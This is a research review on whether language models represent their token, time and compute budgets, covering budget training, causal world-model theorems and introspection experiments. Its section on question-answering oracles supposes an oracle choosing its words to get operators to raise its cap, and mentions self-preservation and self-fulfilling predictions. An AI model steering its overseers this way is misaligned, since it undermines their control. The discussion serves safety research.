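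In the first stage of BudgetThinker's training, the length of each solution determined its budget, but when the model is used, the budget is supposed to affect the length. Small budgets therefore went with problems that had short solutions, and a model could have learned to use the budget as a hint about difficulty.

The main objection is that a model may treat even a randomized number as an arbitrary command. If Aggarwal and Welleck had written "blips" instead of "tokens" in L1-Exact's prompts, the same behaviour would have earned the same reward. That training doesn't require the model to link the number to a context window or a server.

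A researcher could test whether a model connects budgets to what it has read about token prices by stating the same limit in tokens and in money. At $15 per million tokens, 2,000 tokens cost three cents. A model that makes the connection should give answers of similar length under "2,000 tokens" and "three cents at $15 per million tokens", while a model that responds to a trained phrase should ignore the price. Failure would be harder to interpret than success, because the model might make the connection but get the arithmetic wrong.

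### The case for internal tracking

An internal count comes from the process it measures, so a developer's mistake in setting up a counter doesn't change what the network has computed from the text in its context. The count also needs no harness, so it works in an ordinary conversation where nobody has mentioned a budget.

An internal estimate of tokens used may also be easier to reuse, because once an early layer has computed it, any later layer can read it. The same estimate could affect whether the model checks a result, when it saves notes, and how it answers a user who asks how long the work has taken. An estimate used in all these ways would look much more like a variable in a causal model than a tendency to stop at a certain point does.

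The best-documented internal count, Haiku's character count, seems to serve mainly for breaking lines. A token counter could be equally narrow, affecting only when the model stops reasoning. A researcher could check by steering the count upward and measuring several behaviours. If the model becomes briefer, saves its notes sooner and reports having written more, the count is general-purpose.

Current models do badly when asked how many tokens a prompt contains. *Context Language Models* (2026), a paper about models that manage their own context, describes a test in which models estimated the token counts of 50 prompts of different lengths. For the longer prompts, the estimates tended to repeat values such as 6.2K, 9.8K and 10.4K. Estimates read from a working counter should rise with prompt length, so the repeated values look more like habitual guesses. But the models might have had a count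 they couldn't report, as in the counting failures caused by routing inside the network.

### Whether both are needed

In the same test, the researchers gave the model a hint by placing a correct token count 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the way through the prompt. The estimates improved, most when the hint came late. To use a hint, the model has to add its own estimate of the remaining tokens to the stated count, so even a poor internal sense of length is useful when the hint covers most of the total.

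One reason to think a model needs both a stated counter and an independent internal count is that comparing them can reveal errors. A model with only the counter can't tell whether a change in it reflects tokens used or a mistake. If the countdown jumps back to its full value in the middle of a job, a model that also tracks its own usage can reasonably conclude that software computes the figure and has made a mistake. This is causal knowledge because it places the figure downstream of usage in the causal graph. A model with only an internal count can track its usage but has no indication of what limit applies.

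A model needs evidence of its usage that doesn't depend on the counter in its context, and a source for the limit and what the limit means. The evidence doesn't have to come from a dedicated counter in the activations, so combining a stated budget with internal tracking isn't the only option. The model could reread its transcript and roughly add up the lengths, or run a tokenizer if it has one. It also has to apply general facts about language models to itself. Experiments on introspection and on what models infer from their training data can help show whether models do this.

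### When good performance requires a causal model

If a system performs well enough across enough different conditions, its behaviour must contain a causal model of them. Richens and Everitt proved a precise version of this claim. In their setting, an agent sees part of its environment and makes one decision, and its utility depends on both the decision and the environment. A local intervention then changes the environment by altering one variable according to a rule that doesn't refer to the others, such as fixing its value or adding a constant. Random mixtures of such interventions also count. The agent is told what has changed but gets no practice in the new conditions.

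If an agent makes the best decision under every such change, one can reconstruct from its policy the causal graph and all its probabilities, for every variable that affects the utility. If the agent falls slightly short of the best score, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors proportional to the shortfall, and may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find good decisions under such changes.

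An agent's decisions can reveal its causal knowledge, as in this invented example. A provider's servers are sometimes busy, which sometimes causes the software to impose a small cap. The agent can write a full answer, worth 0.9 under a large cap and nothing under a small one, or a brief answer, worth 0.6 under either. The full answer is better when the chance of a small cap is below one third.

An experimenter now forces the servers to be busy with probability p and idle otherwise, and tells the agent what p is. The agent switches to brief answers when p passes 0.5. If idle servers never lead to a small cap, then at the switching point:

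0.5 × P(small cap | do(busy)) = 1/3

We can therefore infer from the agent's choices that forcing the servers to be busy produces a small cap two thirds of the time. If busy servers and small caps had only occurred at the same time of day, without one causing the other, an optimal agent would never have switched. The proof uses many such switching points to recover the whole graph.

The theorem has several conditions:

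- The agent has to do well under changes to every relevant variable, including variables it can't observe.
- The best decision has to depend on the environment.
- The decision must not itself alter the part of the environment that affects the utility.
- The result fails for a few finely balanced environments, which Richens and Everitt show to be negligibly rare.

Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that the agent's actions don't change its environment. This excludes most budget problems, since each token an agent writes also fills its context. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop this assumption, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version of the theorem for agents whose actions change their environment.

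### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied an agent that faces many goals in one environment whose rules never change. A goal can require up to n subgoals in sequence. The agent achieves each goal with at least a fraction 1 − δ of the highest possible probability. Let P be the chance that a certain action leads from one given state to another. Then one can recover an estimate of P from the agent's policy, with an error of at most:

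√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and an agent that can handle goals with 101 subgoals succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, the estimate is within 0.1 of the truth. With 1,001 subgoals, it is within about 0.03.

The method offers the agent a bet. The agent must try the action n times, and its first move commits it to getting either at most k successes or more than k. An agent that tends to pick the likelier side will switch sides when k is near the expected number of successes, so the value of k at which it switches reveals its estimate of P.

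Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes doesn't need a model like this, since its policy need not contain any information about P. They also caution that their main theorem shows only that the policies of the agents it covers encode a world model, not that those agents use it to plan.

This kind of world model contains less causal information than the one in the 2024 theorem. It predicts the next state of the environment but may not specify how variables within that state affect each other. For example, if high latency and a small cap always appear together after a busy period, an agent could predict both perfectly without representing whether slow responses make the software lower the cap or the lower cap has some other cause. The agent needs this causal information to handle a software change that breaks the link, but not to handle new goals.

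The theorem's assumptions also fit a language model's substrate badly. They require that every state be reachable from every other, but an agent can't return to a response that software has ended. They require the agent to observe everything, but prices, hardware and server load are usually hidden from it.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state. In the proof for hidden states, the best strategy after the first move is to act at random until the goal comes about, which works because taking longer carries no penalty. Cifuentes warns that adding such a penalty might make the result false. A compute budget is one such penalty, so the extension may not cover agents that work under one. The extension also defines goals in terms of the true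 state of the world. If goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the rest.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that an agent performs well on average, and shows that its memory must then distinguish histories that look alike at the moment but lead to clearly different outcomes on the tests. For example, an agent may face the same question after using 3,000 tokens or 150,000, and it can tell the two situations apart only if it has some record of usage. But Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

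He also proved that perfect knowledge of interventions doesn't generally answer counterfactual questions about a particular case. For example, an agent could know that summarizing at the halfway point lets 90 per cent of similar runs finish, but not whether this run, which the software cut off, would have finished if it had summarized then. That depends on how the random choices made during the run would have turned out in that case.

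### What training would have to vary

All these results concern conditions that differ between tasks. If a model always trains under the same cap in the same harness, it can perform well there by learning to keep its outputs to roughly the right length, without knowing how the cap works. The next table applies this reasoning informally to the steps above, since no one has proved the theorems for real language models and harnesses.

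| What differs between training runs | What good performance requires |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A suitable typical length |
| The size of the cap | How much room there is |
| Whether the software cuts off, penalizes or tolerates an overrun | The consequence of reaching the cap |
| Whether the cap covers output, the whole window or time | The source of the limit |
| Whether summarizing, saving notes or asking for more works | The levers |

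Budget training of the kind Lamb and colleagues used varies only the size of the cap. The agent receives the figure each time, so it doesn't have to work it out.

Variation has no effect unless the reward depends on it. The 2024 theorem recovers only variables that affect the agent's utility, and Lamb and colleagues' control model, which had no penalty for exceeding its budget, did not adjust to it. A reward for correct answers alone creates no pressure for a model to represent the price of electricity or the speed of a chip. A latency penalty would create pressure to represent speed, but only if the model trained on hardware of different speeds and could detect which it was using.

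Deployment can provide the variation instead, because the theorems don't depend on where an agent's knowledge comes from. If a model performs well in a wide range of unfamiliar harnesses, with different caps and remedies, then its policy must contain the relevant causal information, even if the model learned it from documentation in pretraining. Doing well in a few harnesses wouldn't establish this, because a cautious habit, such as always saving notes early, would succeed in many harnesses without any model of how they work.

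The theorems also set only a minimum on what a model must learn. A model may learn more about its substrate than its tasks require, so a lack of variation in training doesn't guarantee that the model is ignorant of its substrate.

### Systems meant only to answer questions

In some AI safety proposals, it would be an advantage for a system not to know which machine it runs on. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) proposes an oracle (an AI system that only answers questions) whose model of the world gives no special status to the machine it runs on or to the consequences of its own outputs. In Byrnes's example, the oracle runs on a supercomputer in Mexico. It may have read in the news that an AI project is using that supercomputer, but it doesn't conclude that it is that project. Users would ask it for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer, then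 try the treatment it describes.

Byrnes argued that such a system would have no basis for deception or self-preservation, because it wouldn't represent itself as something in the world. He presented the idea as preliminary brainstorming.

Budget information threatens this separation. In the discussion under his post, Byrnes explained that before a system can steer events on purpose, it must know both what operations it performs, such as having just written a value to memory, and what those operations lead to. He wanted to keep out the first kind of knowledge. A usage counter supplies it by putting a measurement of the system's own run into the text it reads. He also noted that flaws in the code could leak facts about the physical machine into the world model. An unplanned dependence on timing would be one example.

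A bare count is probably harmless. Haiku needs a character count to predict line breaks in any text, and the count doesn't mark the text as Haiku's own. The concern is more serious at the later steps, where a system represents that its own writing will cause a cutoff and that some action could prevent it. An oracle that represents both might write an answer that prompts its operators to raise the cap. The answer could be an honest request, but the system would still be choosing its words for their effect on the people running it.

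One commenter replied that nobody knows how to build a self-unaware system. The commenter argued that knowing you affect the world often helps you predict it, so a powerful predictor would tend to develop such knowledge. The commenter expected this of two of Byrnes's three examples, including a descendant of GPT-2, and Byrnes conceded that the remaining example was less clear than he had claimed. Later findings about token counts partly support the commenter. Even an untrained transformer carries information about position, so leaving out the counter doesn't remove all information about the system's progress.

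Another commenter doubted that self-unawareness would be enough for safety, since evolution has no concept of itself yet acts in some ways like a process that preserves itself and acquires resources. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises the related problem that an oracle trained to predict accurately has an incentive to give answers that make the world more predictable, including self-fulfilling prophecies.

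In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with a component that answers questions by estimating probabilities. To prevent self-fulfilling predictions, they would have the system make predictions about a simulated world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect on anything else. They don't rely on keeping it ignorant of itself.

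This is an intervention in the sense defined above, roughly do(the system's influence = none). To carry it out, the world model has to identify which effects come from the system and remove them. The proposal therefore seems to require some third-person causal knowledge of the system, even though Byrnes wanted to leave out any special knowledge of it. If the model omitted one route by which its answers reach the world, its predictions would still include the effects of that route.

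Compute budgets create another difficulty, because a well-calibrated system would have to take some account of how much compute it had used. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to learn how reliable its own outputs are, and they expect its answers to get closer to the correct probabilities as it gets more computing power. An estimate produced with little compute should then come with more uncertainty than one produced with a lot. External software could record the compute and widen the uncertainty afterwards, in which case the system itself wouldn't need to track its compute.

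Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people could turn Scientist AI into an agent just by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out its suggestions and feeding back the results. Such a loop is a harness, and as its history grew, someone would have to cap the history, summarize old text and perhaps add a counter. The system would then begin to receive the same budget information as any other agent.

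## Evidence on whether knowledge of a budget spreads to other self-knowledge

No published study seems to train a model on one kind of budget signal and then test what it knows about the rest of its substrate, although a limited search could have missed one. Nor does any study seem to test transfer between budgets for tokens, tool calls, elapsed time and money. The agents that Lamb and colleagues trained generalized to new values of a familiar budget, but this doesn't show that they learned other facts about the system.

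A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could compare agents trained to stay within a budget shown by a token counter with a control model trained on the same tasks without a penalty for exceeding it. They would ask both about things the training never covered, such as whether the cap includes tool results, what happens to an unfinished answer, and how many seconds the run has taken. If the trained agents did better than the control, their knowledge of the budget would have spread. If both did equally well, the answers probably came from pretraining.

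The existing evidence is indirect because none of it involves budget training. It concerns whether models can state facts that their training only implied, whether their reports about themselves depend on their internal states, and whether they can estimate their own running time.

### Facts that training only implied

A model trained under an unstated cap gets evidence about the cap only from which of its answers earn a reward. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model can combine scattered evidence of this sort into a fact it can state. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances between known cities and hidden cities with labels such as "City 50337", which stood for Paris. Each hidden city had about 5,000 examples, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single example revealed the city's identity.

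The researchers then asked the models to name the hidden cities, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning, and the models were right 56 per cent of the time. In multiple-choice questions about local food, where the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57 per cent. GPT-3.5 had therefore linked the inferred fact to its existing knowledge of the world. A model would have to link a cap to its other knowledge in the same way for the cap to become part of a causal model.

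An unstated cap has no label like "City 50337", but another task in the study didn't use labels either. The models saw sets of three inputs and outputs produced by one of two hidden functions, such as x − 1 and 3x, and the prompt asked them only to map the input to the output. They learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but did poorly, though better than the baseline, when asked which two of five functions they had trained on. This is the closest parallel to an absorbed cap, and it suggests that a model could follow a cap very well but barely be able to say what it is.

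The rewarded answers would, taken together, contain plenty of evidence about the cap. Suppose their lengths are spread evenly between zero and the cap, B. The longest of n answers then has an expected length of:

B · n / (n + 1)

With a cap of 8,000 tokens and 1,000 rewarded answers, that is 7,992 tokens. But GPT-3.5 learned about the hidden cities by writing out distances, whereas reinforcement learning never requires a model to state the length of its answers. The model would have to connect a length that exists only in its activations with the words it uses for lengths. It could also infer the right number but mistake the reason for it, since a developer who dislikes long answers could give the same rewards.

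The study also put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 that hadn't been trained on them, and the model essentially failed to identify the cities. Training can therefore give a model knowledge that it doesn't work out from its context. This is weak evidence against stated budgets, because a model that is told its budget doesn't have to infer it. The model in the comparison also saw far fewer examples than the trained one and couldn't reason in writing.

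### Describing behaviour learned in training

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, such as choosing risky gambles. The models could then describe the behaviour they had been trained on, although their training contained no descriptions of it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of those set-ups with open models. They trained adapters (small additions to a model's weights) and measured the share of answers that showed awareness of the trained behaviour.

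| Trained behaviour | Tiny adapter in one layer | Larger adapters in all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky gambles | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 85% | 82% |
| Getting another player to say "ring" | 66% | 72% |
| Getting another player to say "spring" | 56% | 68% |

Some of the questions were easy, such as one that asked for a one-word answer on whether the model preferred risk or safety. *Tell me about yourself* also trained models on the behaviour but not on describing it, and *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls the resulting ability to describe it unreliable.

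Bozoukov and colleagues got nearly the same rates by adding a single vector to the activations of a model without the adapter. This suggests that the vector pushes the network towards risk both when it chooses gambles and when it describes itself, so no part of the network has to detect the gambles. Training under a 4,000-token cap could likewise add a "concise" direction to a model's activations. The model would then correctly call itself concise without representing the size of the cap or the software that enforced it.

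The researchers also tested whether the vectors for one behaviour made a model describe the other. Vectors from the gambling task produced self-aware answers about insecure code only 18 to 22 per cent of the time, and vectors from the coding task did so for gambling 10 to 11 per cent of the time. This is evidence against a general ability to describe one's own behaviour. It is weaker evidence against spread between kinds of budget, because a token limit and a time limit have much more in common than gambling and code security do.

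A learned number would be a closer parallel to a cap than a learned preference for risk. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) in which models learned to weight the features in a classification problem by randomly generated numbers. The models reported those numbers accurately, so a model trained under a fixed cap might be able to report roughly what the cap was. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may draw on stored self-knowledge rather than real-time monitoring. Stored knowledge would be enough to report a fixed cap, but not to report u.

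To test whether capped training changes what models can report about themselves, researchers could ask the 4k-trained and 8k-trained models of Zavidnyi and colleagues how long their answers usually are and what limit applied in training. If the two models gave the same answers, the training would have changed their behaviour but not what they could report.

### Predicting their own answers

A model may know things about itself that no other model could learn from the same data. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 70B to answer questions about its own hypothetical responses, such as what the second character would be. They trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own responses with 48.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 31.8 per cent for GPT-4o. When both models were trained to predict GPT-4o's responses instead, GPT-4o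 scored 49.4 per cent and Llama 36.6 per cent.

The advantage can't come from visible text, because neither model was shown the response. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally simulates its answer and then reports the property it was asked about. That would work for a one-word answer but not for a long one. The trained models did fail on questions about long responses, and when asked to predict the length of their own response, they did no better than a constant guess.

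This failure matters for budgets because a model can't estimate R without forecasting the length of its work. Sheng and colleagues' probes did predict the length of reasoning before it started, but the two results don't conflict, because that study used other models and mathematics problems of very different difficulty.

Binder and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a direct test of whether self-knowledge spreads. They gave their trained models the Situational Awareness Dataset, a set of tasks that measures what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. The models improved at predicting tokens, a task similar to their training, but not consistently at the others. Training on one kind of self-knowledge therefore didn't reliably improve other kinds, at least for models from 2024 and training unrelated to compute.

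More recent models don't seem to know much about their own tendencies either. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine evaluations to measure the behaviour of nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. One evaluation, for example, tested whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. They then asked each model to predict how often it behaves in these ways, and calculated how well the predictions correlated with the measured behaviour.

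| What the researchers asked | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about capable AI agents in general, with the same questions | 0.28 |
| The other models about themselves, with the same questions (average) | 0.35 |

Seeing the test questions helped predict a model's behaviour, but asking the model about itself did not. Larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's answers about itself reflect a general theory of AI assistants and a bias in its own favour. Fine-tuning a model on a record of its behaviour taught it to make narrow predictions that didn't transfer broadly. It also changed the model's behaviour, so the predictions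 partly described how the model had behaved before fine-tuning.

Researchers could use Blandfort and Pawar's control to interpret a model's answers about its budget. They would ask the same question about an AI agent in general and count only the difference between the two answers as self-knowledge.

### Inferring the sampling temperature

The sampling temperature, T, is a setting of the decoding software and therefore part of a model's substrate. It controls how random the choice of the next token is:

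probability of a token ∝ exp(score / T)

If the network scores one token 2 points above another, the software picks the higher-scoring token about 55 times as often as the other at a temperature of 0.5 and about 4 times as often at 1.5. The network computes the scores before the software applies the temperature, so the temperature can affect the activations only through the tokens the software has already chosen.

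Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its own sampling temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". They count this as a minimal form of introspection because the temperature caused the style of the sentence and the style caused the report. They didn't measure how often the model was right.

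Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, showed that the style of a sentence alone can determine what temperature a model reports. They asked four newer models for a factual, neutral or crazy sentence at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, a model's reports about itself were no better than chance or than another model's guesses from the same prompt and sentence.

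In principle, a network could do better by comparing the tokens in its answer with the scores it gave them and detecting how often the software picked an unlikely one. Another model would have to use its own, slightly different scores. The results contain no evidence that models use this method, although a single sentence has few tokens to compare.

Song and colleagues would reserve the word introspection for a process that is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Counting the tokens used could never meet that standard, because anyone with the text and a tokenizer can count them exactly with very little computation. An internal count can still be useful for pacing, but it gives the model no information about itself that an outsider lacks, whereas a forecast of its remaining work might.

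### Reports about injected concepts

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ruled out visible text as the source of a model's report by changing its activations directly. Lindsey told Claude models in the prompt that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added a vector for a concept such as dust or poetry to the activations. A response counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then named it correctly.

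Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated yes-or-no questions, so a general bias toward yes doesn't explain its reports. The internal change therefore caused the reports, at least in the trials that succeeded.

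A second experiment is more relevant to budgets. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's previous answer and asked about it. The model said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the bread vector into the activations before that word, the model said the word was intended. Its judgement therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the text. A model that writes its own counts of tokens used, as Seed-OSS does, might use the same kind of check to notice that software had changed one of them.

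Later researchers confirmed the basic effect and questioned what it means. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found a similar signal in three open models. The signal weakened in the final layers, so a model may contain more information about an injection than its answers show. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Rivera and Africa trained models to detect injections with up to 95.5 per cent accuracy and to name 71.2 per cent of concepts they hadn't been trained on. The same paper describes work by Lederman and Mahowald in which models detected something unusual but often made up the concept.

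Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect injections specifically or only notice that something is odd. They added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but they left the activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they could answer only "injection" or "nothing". But they often labelled the new trials as injections, and they couldn't reliably tell the two apart even when "manipulated prompt" was an option. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, which might do better.

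A model that compares a counter with its own count faces much the same problem. If it can't tell a change in its input from a change in its own state, it may notice that the two counts disagree, but it couldn't conclude that the counter is wrong.

### Estimating running time

Knowledge of tokens would have to spread to hardware before a model could estimate how long it runs:

running time ≈ tokens / tokens per second + time spent on tools

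In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds each of 68 tasks would take them, then timed the models on those tasks.

| Model | Median ratio of estimate to actual time | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |

GPT-5's time estimates gave some indication of which tasks would take longer, but were typically about six times too high. Garikaparthi thinks the OpenAI models' estimates were on a human scale. The two small open models' estimates were usually too low and had no significant relation to the real times.

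To test whether the models relied on how hard a task looked, Garikaparthi picked 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder finished sooner. GPT-5 chose the slower task in only two of them, which is consistent with judging by apparent difficulty. But the sample is tiny, and some of the time differences were small, such as 9.4 seconds against 10.1.

Estimating how long a task took should be easier after the task, because the model can then use the length of its output. GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that took 19, a much smaller error than before the task. GPT-4o's error grew, with an estimate of 42 seconds for tasks that took 8. In agent tasks with several steps, it estimated 30 seconds for runs that took 10 minutes.

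Garikaparthi attributes the failures to a lack of experience of elapsed time. The failures don't show that the models had no count of their tokens, because even a model with a perfect count would need its speed to work out the time. Asking for tokens and seconds separately would show whether the count or the speed is wrong. If a model correctly says that it wrote 400 tokens but says that this took 40 seconds, it has assumed a speed of 10 tokens per second, and stating the actual speed in the prompt could correct that. Newer models have since been released and may do better.

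An agent can't work out how much time has passed from its generation speed alone, either. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) measured how agents spent a wall-clock budget and found that running tools took 54 to 73 per cent of it, depending on the model. At those rates, an agent that had spent 30 seconds generating text could have been running for anywhere from 65 to 111 seconds.

The missing facts are easy to state in a prompt. *How Long Will My Language Model Run?* (2026) gives a model a list of settings, such as the batch size, and asks it to predict the running time in milliseconds. The model making the prediction need not be the one that runs, so success would show knowledge of hardware in general rather than self-knowledge.

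*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) has a model judge which of two responses took longer to generate, given timestamps that either match the lengths of the texts or contradict them. When they contradict the lengths, the model's answer could show whether it relies on the stated times or infers them from length.

### Which kind of budget knowledge the results favour

In the table, a result favours stated signals if it suggests that a model would need to get facts about its substrate from text. It favours internal learning if the model had information that wasn't in its context.

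| Result | Favours | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Naming hidden cities, in *Connecting the Dots* | Internal learning | Weak, because the cities had labels |
| Describing trained behaviour, by Bozoukov and colleagues | Internal learning | Very weak, because one vector may explain it |
| Predicting short answers, by Binder and colleagues | Internal learning | Moderate for access, but with little spread |
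| Generic self-descriptions, by Blandfort and Pawar | Stated signals | Moderate |
| Temperature reports, by Song and colleagues | Stated signals | Moderate |
| Injected concepts, by Lindsey | Internal learning | Weak, because most trials failed |
| Running-time estimates, by Garikaparthi | Stated signals | Moderate for time, weak for tokens |

The evidence somewhat favors stated signals over internal tracking, but mostly because the experiments found that internal access was narrow or absent. That leaves text as the likelier source of a model's knowledge about its substrate. None of the experiments showed that a model learns anything from reading a counter about the software that produces it.
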